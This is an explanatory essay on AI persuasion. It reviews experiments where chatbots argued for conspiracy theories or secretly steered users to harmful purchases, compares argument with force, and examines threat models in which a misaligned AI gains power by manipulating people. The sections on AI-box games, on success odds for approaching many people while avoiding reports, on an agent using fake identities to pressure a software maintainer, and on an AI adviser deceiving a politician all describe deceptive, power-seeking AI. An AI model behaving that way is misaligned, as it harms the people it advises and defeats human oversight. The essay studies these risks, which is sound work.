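| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
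| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, the models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth than when they argued for a conspiracy theory. In the first two experiments, participants also thought the model arguing for the conspiracy made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

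Making more false claims didn't make a model more persuasive here either. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, but Gemini increased belief by less. GPT-5.2, which the table leaves out, usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favor, so belief fell by 14 points. So whether a model misleads people depends heavily on how its developer trained it, which a listener can't see.

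Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the harm by about two-thirds, partly because it then refused to argue for the theory in 15 percent of conversations. When it did argue, it made few false claims but still had 64 percent of its usual effect. It could still select suggestive facts and leave out their context. Like the friend who heard about twenty real coin tosses, a listener who checked each statement would have found little wrong.

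In some of the results, the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Corrections also worked. After the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief ended about six points below its starting level. The person worried about aircraft ended at 10 percent. But these corrections came immediately, from someone who knew exactly which claims were false, and people whom a chatbot misleads at home usually get no such correction.

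People also seem to require more before they repeat a claim in public than before they privately believe it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though nobody actually published anything. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people willing to publish a supportive post by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it by Claude and Grok each raised that share by only about nine points, which might be due to chance.

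Maynard speculates that educated people who use AI heavily may be more vulnerable because they rely on it more and feel sure they would notice a problem. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, and that more educated people were slightly harder to persuade. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, which fits his idea better. These findings don't test his hypothesis directly, because the researchers didn't control how much anyone used or trusted AI.

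### An assistant with a hidden aim

The persuaders in these experiments argued openly for a position. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants that pretended to help. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first gave neutral advice. The second had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three knew the participant's scores on a short personality test.

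Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or personal problems such as a conflict with a friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that resembled an online scam and one with a low price but continuing subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

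For purchases, people preferred the good option after 55 percent of conversations with the neutral assistant and 29 percent with either manipulative one. For personal problems, the figures were about 50 percent and 32 percent. People switched to a harmful product in 28 percent of cases with the neutral assistant and about 60 percent with the manipulative ones. These figures come from the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives 36 percent instead of 28 for the neutral assistant, but the conclusion is the same.

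The list of tactics made no clear difference to people's choices, but it did make the manipulation easier to notice. Without being asked, 29 percent of people who discussed purchases with the assistant with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13 percent for the one without the list and nobody for the neutral one. Even so, about four in five of them called the assistant helpful.

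Checking facts would have caught only a little of this manipulation. In conversations about purchases, the assistant with the list of tactics fabricated information in about 4 percent of its replies. It more often made people feel good (30 percent) or diverted their attention (23 percent), and neither tactic gives a listener an error to find.

But the participants could hardly have protected themselves by checking. The products were imaginary and had no brand names, so there were no reviews to read or sellers to look up. Participants also spent no money. More than a quarter of cases with the neutral assistant ended in a switch to a harmful product, so some people may not have thought hard about their choices.

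### What a shift of 13 points means

The AI in the 2026 political experiments moved people by about 13 points on average. That could take someone from 45 to 58, or from leaning slightly against a policy to leaning slightly in favour. This is a large effect for 15 minutes of typing, but far from control over what someone believes. By the 2025 study's estimate, the best combination of its methods would move people by about 16 points, or by 26 if they disagreed at first.

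Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. A single conversation is therefore much more useful to a persuader who needs a decision that day than to one who wants to change someone's outlook. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the change last.

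All the participants had chosen to take part in a study, and those in the political and charity experiments were paid. Outside a study, few people may be willing to spend 14 minutes reading long, factual messages about housing policy. The persuaders were also strangers who could only type. A friend, a doctor or a good salesman in the same room might be more persuasive than the canvassers were, and the experiments can't show whether AI would still have an advantage over someone like that.

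The participants also had little to lose. Being wrong about a policy had no consequences for them, and the money they gave away was a bonus they had just received. They had no reason to suspect a deceiver and no reward for resisting one, so the experiments mostly show how people respond when they are not watching for deception.

People make some decisions much more carefully than the ones in these experiments. Someone about to buy a house may wait a week and hire a surveyor, and a bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer. No experiment described here gave people a decision like these, with time to think, colleagues to consult and a serious penalty for being fooled. The small effect on what people would post in public suggests they become more cautious when they have something to lose, but a reputation for accuracy is worth less to most people than their savings. The persuaders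 also worked under limits that a determined deceiver might escape. For example, none of them could spend weeks winning one person's trust before asking for anything.

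## How does overpowering someone by argument compare with overpowering them by force?

People talk about arguments as if they were fights, in which they attack claims, defend positions and lose ground, and whoever runs out of replies loses. The experiments show how far a skilled persuader can change people's views, but not whether losing an argument leaves someone as helpless as losing a fight.

### The force of an argument

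In a passage quoted in *Robert Nozick* (Schmidtz, 2002), the American philosopher Robert Nozick describes philosophy as a coercive activity, because a strong argument makes someone believe its conclusion whether she wants to or not. But philosophers have only a weak penalty for people who refuse. If she doesn't mind being called "irrational", she can "skip away happily" with her old belief. Even if an argument left her no possible answer, she might sit there smiling in silence. Nozick suggests that philosophers may need arguments that set up reverberations in the brain and kill anyone who rejects the conclusion.

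An argument works only on someone who lets it change her mind, whereas a punch hurts the victim whatever she thinks.

Nozick also saw that a listener can reject a speaker's conclusion and still be influenced by the speaker. People who estimate someone's height by saying how far it differs from five feet give lower estimates than people who start from six feet. He thought other people's theories influence a reader's views in the same way. Someone who rejects an argument may therefore still be thinking about the question in the arguer's terms.

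The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas used the language of force more approvingly when he wrote of the "unforced force of the better argument", meaning that people feel bound to accept good reasons although nobody threatens them. His early model was the coffee houses and salons of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, people there treated differences in status as a private matter, so in theory they judged arguments by common standards rather than by who was speaking. Habermas acknowledged that in practice almost all of them were educated men with property.

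His phrase describes what happens when the better argument wins. But a listener who feels compelled to agree can't tell from the feeling alone whether the argument is better or the speaker is more skilled at arguing. She can also resist after losing the argument, either by keeping her old belief or by accepting the new one and not acting on it. Habermas (1998) wrote that moral insight has only the "weak force" of reasons for belief, so people can know what they ought to do and still not do it.

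### Changing the options or changing the choice

Philosophers often distinguish coercion, which changes a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves her options alone but corrupts the way she chooses among them. Joseph Raz draws roughly this distinction in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

In the encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Kiener divides coercion into two types. Physical coercion moves or confines the victim's body, and she need not do anything herself. Volitional coercion usually works through a threat and requires her to act. For example, a robber who says "Your money or your life" needs his victim to hand over the money.

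Suppose a man wants an elderly widow's savings. He could hold her down and take the cash from her desk. He could threaten to hurt her unless she transfers the money, so that she can't keep both her savings and her safety. Or he could talk her into investing in a company that doesn't exist. In that case she could safely refuse, but she sees no reason to.

A single act can work partly by persuasion and partly by something closer to force. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses Joel Rudinow's example of a man called Smith who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. When the admitting officer turns him away, Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police bring him back and recommend that the clinic keep him overnight, and the officer gives in. Smith manipulated the police by making them believe he might kill himself. He manipulated the officer by leaving no workable alternative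 to admitting him, which looks more like coercion. Noggle calls the first kind of manipulation psychological and the second situational.

Checking what someone says protects only against being overpowered psychologically. Smith never deceived the officer, but the officer had to admit him anyway because Smith had deceived the police.

### Force, threats and deception compared

The table compares the three ways in which the man could take the widow's savings.

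| | Physical force | Threat | Deceptive argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must she cooperate? | No | Yes, by obeying | Yes, by listening, believing and acting |
| Can she leave? | Only if she can break free | Only if she can escape the penalty | Usually |
| Does she notice? | Almost always | Yes, or it has no effect | Often not |
| Can bystanders see it and help? | Often | Sometimes | Only if they know the facts |
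| What must he know about her? | Where she is | What she fears | What she would believe |
| Cost of each further victim | High | Lower, until someone refuses | Very low |
| How easily can others undo it? | They can free her, but injuries may last | They can remove the threat | They must first convince her |

In the first two rows, a person facing an argument is better off than one facing force. A weaker person can't refuse to be hit, but the widow can hang up on a man far cleverer than she is. She can also believe every word he says and still leave her money in the bank. Neither requires any skill, although a person who always refused would also lose good advice.

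The deceiver has the advantage in the third row, because the widow will refuse only if she sees a reason to. Someone who has lost a fight knows it and wants help, but the widow who has bought shares in an imaginary company thinks she has made a good investment. If her daughter objects, she may defend the investment with the arguments the man gave her, and she may recommend it to her friends. The daughter then has to argue with her mother before she can do anything about the man.

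Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure can work on people who see exactly what is going on, so Noggle and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both object to defining manipulation as hidden influence, as some philosophers do. A manipulator can also make later tactics harder to resist by making the victim doubt her own judgement. If Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, he can make her doubt her judgement so that she relies on his. If she then suspects him of something, she has learned to distrust the suspicion.

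Bystanders have a similar difficulty. A neighbour who sees the man holding the widow down knows at once that something is wrong. If the neighbour sees them drinking tea, he can't tell that anything is wrong unless he hears the conversation and knows that the company doesn't exist. But a written argument leaves a record. The daughter can show the man's emails to an accountant months later, whereas a threat made in private may leave no evidence except the widow's word.

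A persuader can succeed without knowing much about his victims if he approaches enough people, though persuading a particular person seems to require knowing more about them than robbing them does. If one person in a thousand would fall for a fraud, someone who emails it to a million people finds about a thousand victims without having to identify them in advance. A robber with the same success rate would be caught long before he succeeded. Language models further reduce the effort each attempt takes, and tailoring their messages added little in the political experiments. An argument that almost everyone can resist may therefore do more total damage than an irresistible weapon.

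It is less clear which kind of harm others can undo more easily. If the police arrest the man who threatened the widow, she will stop obeying him at once. Coercion can also invalidate consent, as Kiener explains, so she may not be bound by a contract she signed under a serious threat. Deceived people have to learn the truth first. They may then change their minds readily, as participants in the conspiracy experiments did, but correcting the widow's belief won't bring back money she has already sent. Some harm done by force, such as a death, can't be undone at all.

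### Does debate favour the side that is right?

Scott Alexander's essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* compares argument and force by which side each one helps. He calls violence a symmetric weapon because bad people can punch as hard as good ones. He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, done properly, it can prove only true things, which makes it stronger in the hands of people who are right.

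Alexander expects the objection that a good cause may attract more soldiers to its army. He replies that it attracts them because people have already accepted its ideas. Opponents of fascism outnumber fascists today, but they did not gain that advantage by winning fistfights. In his view, violence adds nothing to the advantage and may reduce it by favouring whoever is more ruthless.

His argument is about true and false claims, although he writes about good and bad people. A bad person can use sound reasoning to argue for a true claim, as when a burglar persuades an accomplice that a house is empty.

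Alexander also thinks that much of what might be called argument doesn't favor the truth. He counts rhetoric, emotional appeals and compelling documentaries as symmetric, since Martin Luther King and Hitler both moved crowds. Only debate under strict conditions counts as asymmetric. Both people must have chosen to take part, stick to the subject, be willing to learn from each other, and accept that the other is about as intelligent as they are. They also need time to look up simple facts, and there can be no audience cheering them on. These conditions rule out debates with a deceiver and debates between very unequal minds.

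Two sides that argue in good faith may not need to be equally able. Alexander describes two teams of researchers who disagreed about whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them hold those beliefs more firmly. The teams designed a larger study together and found that in most cases it doesn't. He claims that this would have worked even if one team had been much less able than the other, as long as both acted in good faith. That seems right, because unequal ability becomes dangerous when the abler side is willing to deceive, and an honest expert has no reason to exploit a weaker colleague's mistakes.

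In a simple model of debate, being right partly makes up for arguing less well. Suppose each side's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total strength, and being right doubles a side's strength. If both sides argue equally well, their strengths are 2 and 1, and the side that is right wins two times in three. If the side that is wrong argues four times as well, the strengths are 2 and 4, and the side that is right wins only one time in three. Without the doubling, it would win one time in five.

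If the abler arguer is equally likely to be on either side, the truth wins about 61 percent of debates, because he wins eight times in nine when he is right and two times in three when he is wrong. Alexander hopes that this kind of small, steady advantage will add up over many years. He points out that convincing 2 percent of voters would have changed the result of three of the four US presidential elections before he wrote. But the 61 percent figure depends on skill being spread evenly between the true and false sides. If the abler party always argues for the false side, the truth loses two debates in three, and holding more debates doesn't help. Someone arguing for the false side could also have changed those elections by convincing 2 percent of voters.

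How much being right helps a side depends on what the listener can test. It helps a great deal when she can check a multiplication or run the sum-check protocol, but it gave the models in the conspiracy experiments no consistent advantage. Debate between unequal minds is therefore an asymmetric weapon only if the listener has a test that a cleverer liar is no more likely to pass.

### When the wrong side has the easier argument

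In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Alexander had second thoughts and suggested that debate might favour the wrong side on some questions. This can happen if the arguments for a false answer are easy to understand and the arguments for the true one are hard. People who study such a question a little will move away from the truth, and might return to it only after more study than anyone has yet done.

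Alexander uses his own changing views on the minimum wage as an example. At 15 he thought it obviously helped the poor. At 20, having learned some economics, he thought it obviously hurt them. At 25 he had read studies that found no job losses, and at 30 he was confused, because one review of 64 studies had found no harm and another of more than 100 had found a lot of harm. He had a reasonable argument for each of his first three views, at least one of which must have been wrong.

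His example of a public debate is over a proposal to pay members of Congress and other senior officials $1 million a year. He calculates that it would cost each American about $2 in tax, and would pay for itself many times over if it attracted people who made even slightly better decisions. But he thinks he would lose the argument on television or Twitter, because an opponent would only have to ask why he wanted to give money to millionaires while single mothers starve. Whether or not he is right about salaries, he needs a minute to explain the proposal, and an opponent can ask that question in five seconds.

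He also claims that in early twentieth-century Britain, the more people knew about economics and social science, the more likely they were to be socialists. Many ordinary people resisted socialism for reasons such as king, country and tradition, and he thinks these reasons turned out better than the intellectuals' arguments. This is weaker evidence because he picked the case knowing how it ended, assumes his readers agree with him about communism, and admits that tradition may have been right by coincidence.

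In all these cases the people arguing may be sincere. A deceiver could do more harm by seeking out such questions, where he can win with arguments that sound better than the true ones. He could also insist on a format that suits him, such as the long, rapid messages that gave the AI its lead over expert debaters. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Asymmetric Weapons*, Ravid records Davis Kingsley's general warning that an asymmetric strategy can favour the bad side.

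Alexander noticed that people already defend themselves against arguments they can't answer by leaving, as Nozick said they could. His parents used to persuade him that he had no good reason to avoid phone calls. He made the calls and hated them, and stopped making them when he left home. Psychiatrists can easily get autistic patients to admit that repetitive movements such as hand-flapping do them no good, but the patients then avoid those psychiatrists and carry on. Alexander thinks the movements do help, although few patients could explain how, so by leaving they protect something true that they can't defend.

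He denies that any of this is a case against reason. He recommends trying ideas on a small scale first and giving unpopular ones time before expecting them to win. A small trial lets people see what happens, so the decision depends less on who argues better.

### Where argument and force combine

A person can refuse to listen to an argument and still suffer because others believe it. If a demagogue persuades 60 percent of voters to expel a minority, the police will come for its members even if they saw through his speeches. They can't refuse the result the way the voters could have refused his argument. Smith's admitting officer was in a milder version of the same position.

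Large-scale force nearly always depends on persuasion of this kind. A dictator can't personally overpower a million people. He needs soldiers and officials who believe in him, want his money or fear one another, and who each expect the rest to obey. Alexander similarly says that violence depends on ideas that have already spread by other means.

Threats can also rest on deception. A robber with a toy gun coerces his victim by giving her a false belief about her options. She could check whether the gun is real, but checking is dangerous. Even if she thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that it is real, and that he would shoot if it were, she should hand over her purse as long as she values her life more than twenty times as much as the purse. The threat can therefore work while she still doubts that the gun is real, whereas a deceiver who only wanted her to believe something would have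 to overcome her doubts. According to Kiener, most theorists would say that the robber hasn't coerced her if she is certain that the gun is fake and gives him the purse out of pity.

The main protection of someone facing an argument is being able to leave. Someone who depends on the other person loses that protection, because leaving would mean giving up what they depend on. Kiener reports that prisoners may feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks, even without a threat, because the guards control everything around them. An offer can have the same effect. David Zimmerman argued in 1981 that it is coercive to offer someone a badly paid job while preventing her from finding a better one.

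An example from Nozick shows why such cases are hard to classify. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Something similar could happen to a company that lets an outside adviser run its accounts until nobody else understands them. If he then offers to stay on condition that the company follows his other advice, he has threatened nobody, and the directors are free to refuse. But refusing would mean chaos, so the quality of his reasons would hardly affect their choice.

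Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on steroids?*, assumes that nobody can literally force another person to believe something, but that people can create conditions that make a belief more likely, as propagandists do. McKenna notes that some philosophers consider even honest reasons coercive when the speaker has power over the listener, because the listener can't separate the strength of the argument from the speaker's standing. A manager may have excellent reasons why an employee should work on Sunday, and the employee may sincerely agree with them, but the employee would find it hard to say how much those reasons contributed to her agreement.

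McKenna is mainly concerned with power over which arguments people hear. Nobody can think of every argument on a subject, so people depend on a "marketplace of arguments" supplied by newspapers, universities and other people. Ideally it would contain the main arguments on each side in fair proportion. AI can produce enormous numbers of arguments, but only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could end up deciding which arguments people hear, which would be a problem even if they meant well.

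If that happened, putting down the phone would protect the widow much less. She could escape one persuader, but her newspaper, her friends and her chatbot might all give her arguments from the same source. Somebody else would have narrowed her choice of what to think without anyone threatening her or lying to her. McKenna presents this as a risk and doesn't claim it has happened. McKenna also doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, because people are naturally wary, but the worry still applies because it is about who controls the supply of arguments.

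### Does greater intelligence bring power?

If argument overpowered people the way strength does, the cleverest people should hold the most power. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that they don't. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, physicists have more of it than presidents, but physicists don't run the world. Some people instead define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas, which he says would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

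Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about where power comes from, because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, he thinks, power comes from the authority and trust to make many people work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate. Intelligence does more for a society than for its individual members. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated companies to out-compete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outwit the world. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and ambitions, but says that training models to write code is a poor way to produce them.

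One commenter argues that this underestimates what a group of AI systems could do. Human groups have to bring together people with different abilities, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. An AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals without the rivalries that divide human groups. The commenter also expects such systems to gain more and more direct control over machines, until they no longer need to persuade anyone.

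Patel's examples show that skill at abstract reasoning is not enough to gain power over people. They don't show that a speaker far better than any human at winning trust would fail to gain power, because no such speaker has existed. The commenter assumes that a capable enough AI would have this skill, but gives no evidence that it can be learned to that degree. The chatbot experiments don't settle the matter either, because they tested single conversations, and the trust that gives a politician power usually takes years to build.

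## How much does this asymmetry add to the danger from manipulative AI?

An AI system on a company's servers can't use physical force, but it talks to people who can act in the physical world and who have passwords and money. Some AI safety researchers worry that a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with what its developers intended, could gain power by persuading those people to act for it. A system that talks to millions of people may need only a few of them to agree, and people rarely refuse an adviser they have come to rely on. The ability to refuse an argument may therefore protect people less than it seems to, even if persuasion is easier to resist than force.

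### From persuasion to power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers which abilities would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control and win support. An AI that lacked social skills but was good at AI research might be able to give itself those skills.

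The argument that persuasion could lead to power has four steps.

1. A capable AI has aims its developers would not accept, and more power would help it achieve them.
2. It needs something that only people can give it, such as permission, money or access to machines.
3. It can persuade enough of those people to provide it.
4. Nobody notices and undoes this in time.

Persuasion is only one way for an AI to get what it needs. AISafety.info, an introductory website, also mentions hacking, new weapons and success in business, and points out that the most straightforward way to persuade people is to pay them. An AI with enough money could hire people who don't know what their work is for. Skill at persuasion therefore adds most to the danger from an AI that can't yet get what it needs by hacking or making money.

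*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives several reasons why an AI might persuade better than a person. It can write many replies and send the best one. It doesn't get tired, and it can keep talking to people whom others find exhausting. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see him every few months, while an AI could remind him as often as works best. But an AI has no body language and has never tasted the food in the restaurant it recommends, and many people distrust new technology or the companies behind it.

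A clever system isn't necessarily good with people, either. Burtell and Woodside describe a program that learned a version of the strategy game Diplomacy by playing only against itself. It beat people in the two-player game but did extremely badly among programs that had learned from human games. A later program, Cicero, predicted what human players intended and negotiated with them. It came first in an online tournament with 21 people.

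Step 3 could be true in three different ways. The AI might be able to convince anyone of anything. It might be only slightly more persuasive than a skilled person, but talk to so many people that some agree. Or people might do what it recommends because its advice has served them well, and hardly need persuading.

### Could an AI convince anyone of anything?

Some people have proposed keeping a dangerous AI in a sealed computer that can only exchange text with its makers, and they often add that they could refuse to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky invented a game to test this. He played the AI, and another person played a gatekeeper who could release it. They typed to each other in private for at least two hours. He promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he wasn't released. Both gatekeepers released him.

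He wrote down most of the rules after those two games. The AI player can promise a cure for cancer within the story, but can't offer the gatekeeper anything real, and tricking her into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper can resist with good logic, bad logic or flat refusal, as long as she keeps talking. Neither player may reveal what happened unless both agree.

According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. The gatekeeper who lost wrote afterwards that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason to win. Another player later reported three wins and three losses as the AI, and one gatekeeper who had held out against him called the experience emotionally wrecking.

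Yudkowsky defends the secrecy by arguing that critics who read the conversation would convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. But secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why a gatekeeper gave in. A player might release the AI because the arguments overwhelmed her, or because she thought a defeat would make people take the danger seriously. In one discussion of the games, participants could recall several published transcripts, but none in which the gatekeeper lost. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

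The rules also remove the best defences of a weaker party. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. She also cannot consult real friends or a committee. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a player describes losing to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, which made everything take three times as long. She would say that the law forbade a test or that she had to check with a colleague. The player still obtained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to constant video from people's phones, and a real AI might have been satisfied with that even though the rules counted it as a loss.

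The games are a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure she could always say no. They don't show that an AI could convince everyone, because gatekeepers won about half of the reported games. A real AI might argue much better than these players did, but a real gatekeeper would have far more than $20 at stake and could go home and think overnight before deciding.

Intelligence also can't make up for every limit on what a persuader may send. One participant in a discussion of the games observed that even the best possible one-character message won't convince anyone of much. There must be some message length below which greater intelligence doesn't help enough, but nobody knows what it is.

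### Are values easier to corrupt than to defend?

Dai, who imagined a system that could argue for any conclusion, has a more general reason to take strong persuasion seriously. Image-recognition programs work well on ordinary pictures, but a deliberate search can find slightly altered pictures that the programs badly misclassify. Dai sees no reason to think human values are different. People may judge sensibly only in the kinds of situation they are used to, and an AI that searched beyond those situations could find arguments or temptations that lead them badly astray.

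He also thinks attackers have an advantage, because a system learning to manipulate people can observe whether someone has accepted the value it was promoting or started to act as intended. There is no such clear feedback for training a system to protect people, since nobody can say exactly how manipulation differs from useful information. People could protect their values by cutting off all contact with other people and machines, but they would then also stop learning from them.

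An AI researcher replied that people may notice when an argument has led them to a strange conclusion, because they can reason explicitly as well as react. Explicit reasoning has worked in many situations that our ancestors never faced. Dai agreed that people's intuitions and reasoning can check each other, and that this often protects them from other people. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true. He also doubted that the protection would hold against a much stronger search.

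The searches researchers have tried so far have had modest results. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing the most promising of many replies at every turn made a model only slightly more persuasive. That search relied on a rough prediction of how a stranger would react to a single conversation, so we can infer little from it about a system that could observe the same person for years. But the result doesn't suggest that most people have a weakness that a little searching will reveal.

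Dai's worry applies even to an AI without harmful aims. An honest assistant asked for the best moral argument on some question might produce one that is persuasive but wrong. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the bigger danger may come after developers have made AI follow instructions, if people still can't tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones. It leaves open whether persuasion is a separate threat or just one example of how hard AI is to align.

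### Would a small advantage over many people be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to convince everyone. The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend, who thought that people already compete so hard for power that little is left for a newcomer to take easily. He also thought that an intruder can take control of a computer suddenly, but that societies adapt as people notice strange events, talk to one another and push back.

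The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries, so an AI could do the same by helping ambitious people. It wouldn't have to pick the right person at the start, since it could support many and concentrate on those who made progress. The author answers the objection that dictators were lucky by arguing that Lenin failed for years until a war created an opportunity, and an AI could wait too. The author also cites users who have harmed their own lives under the influence of chatbots, but grants that they are probably more mentally ill than average.

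These examples show that persuasion can lead to enormous power, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because all three men succeeded. The author admits that most people with such ambitions fail. Supporting many candidates helps only if the failures go unnoticed or nobody minds them. One commenter doubted that persuasion is just a matter of words, noting that Charles Manson controlled his followers partly through drugs and power games. Another thought superhuman persuasion might come much later than superhuman mathematics, because evolution has shaped people to persuade one another but not to prove theorems.

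The disagreement between the author and the friend depends largely on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an AI needs one person to do something for it and has a 1 percent chance of persuading each person it approaches. If it approaches 300 people and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Now suppose it approaches them one at a time, 5 percent of those who refuse report the attempt, and the first report ends the campaign. Each approach then has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 4.95 percent chance of ending in a report. The chance of a success before the first report is therefore 1/(1 + 4.95), or about 17 percent. The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions.

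| What happens | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 300 people, 1% chance with each, nobody reports | 95% |
| 5% of refusals lead to a report, and the first report ends the campaign | 17% |
| The same, but people act on only one report in five | 50% |
| 5% of refusals lead to a report, but the AI approaches only the 30 most persuadable people, with a 10% chance each | 68% |

The last row shows why knowledge of people could matter even if tailored messages add little. An AI can approach everyone if failure has no consequences, so it doesn't need to know who is likely to agree. But when failure is risky, knowing whom to approach raises its chance of success from 17 to 68 percent, even if its argument is worded the same way.

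The 95 percent figure also assumes that people decide independently. Suppose instead that the AI has a single argument, which has a 1 percent chance of working on everyone and otherwise works on nobody. Each person still has a 1 percent chance of agreeing, but the chance that at least one of the 300 agrees is now also 1 percent. If the AI needs ten of the 300 to agree rather than one, its chance of success falls to about one in a thousand even when they decide independently.

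Reports help only if they arrive in time. If the AI approached all 300 people at once, about 15 would report it, but by then someone would probably have agreed. Whether that mattered would depend on what the person could do alone and how quickly others could reverse it. Someone can copy a file in seconds, but starting a political movement takes years, during which many people can watch it grow.

### One maintainer who refused

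Business Standard reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept some code, which the maintainer refused. This happened in July, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

The case shows that an AI agent can try to deceive a person who hasn't volunteered for a persuasion experiment, but it is very little evidence of how often such attempts would work. Even if the same approach succeeded with nine maintainers in ten, one refusal would be unsurprising. It would take about 300 refusals in a row to be reasonably confident that the success rate was below 1 percent. An AI with a 1 percent chance per person would still be likely to succeed at least once if it could approach 300 people.

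Maintainers are also better placed than most people to refuse. They can reject code for any reason, and they can judge it without trusting whoever sent it. The fake identities could make it look as if several people wanted the change, but that wouldn't make the code any safer. Most people who receive a request from a stranger have less to examine.

### Trust earned by useful work

The 2026 post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people are wrong to imagine a persuasive AI as a salesman. Its example is a politician whose AI adviser falsely tells him that a longtime aide is undermining him. By then the adviser has been right about many things. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. So he has no more reason to doubt its surprising claim about the aide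 than he had to doubt its earlier surprising claims, which were true.

The post points out that governments already use AI, in response to the objection that they will adopt it slowly. In January 2026, the US defense secretary announced that the model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The post also argues that trusting a very capable adviser will usually be in people's interest, in response to those who might object that people resist beliefs that go against their interests. It adds that politicians who slow down to check everything may lose to rivals who don't.

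The remaining objection is that someone will expose the lie. According to the post, the politician might never see the correction, because the AI may summarise his reading and decide what reaches him, and even if he did see it, it would be one argument against many. The post adds that people have often kept false beliefs despite correction, as when tobacco executives went on claiming that smoking was safe. This is a weak example, because the executives had a financial reason to claim this whether or not they believed it.

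Jones and Bergen's review describes a less dramatic version of the same danger. People who treat chatbots as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners may come to defer to them. If advertising pays for those chatbots, as it pays for search engines, companies could sell influence over their advice to the highest bidder, even if the chatbots have no aims of their own.

The commenter who compared AI systems with technical advisers granted that these advisers are often biased and quite influential, but pointed out that democracies have survived this. They asked what catastrophic belief an AI could spread that human advisers couldn't.

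The post's author had no particular belief in mind, and suggested that many small decisions might add up to a catastrophe. The author also pointed out that a human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking about whether the adviser is right. An AI, by contrast, might advise the politician, his staff and his opponents, and also write the summaries they would use to check its advice.

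The commenter then agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI that capable, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it, because the AI in the story only has to be good at its job, not at persuading people.

The commenter is right about the word, and the difference affects what people should do. If a politician follows an AI's advice because it is usually good, rules that make the AI less eloquent won't help him. He needs evidence that it won't lie when lying would benefit it, and a record of good advice is only weak evidence of that.

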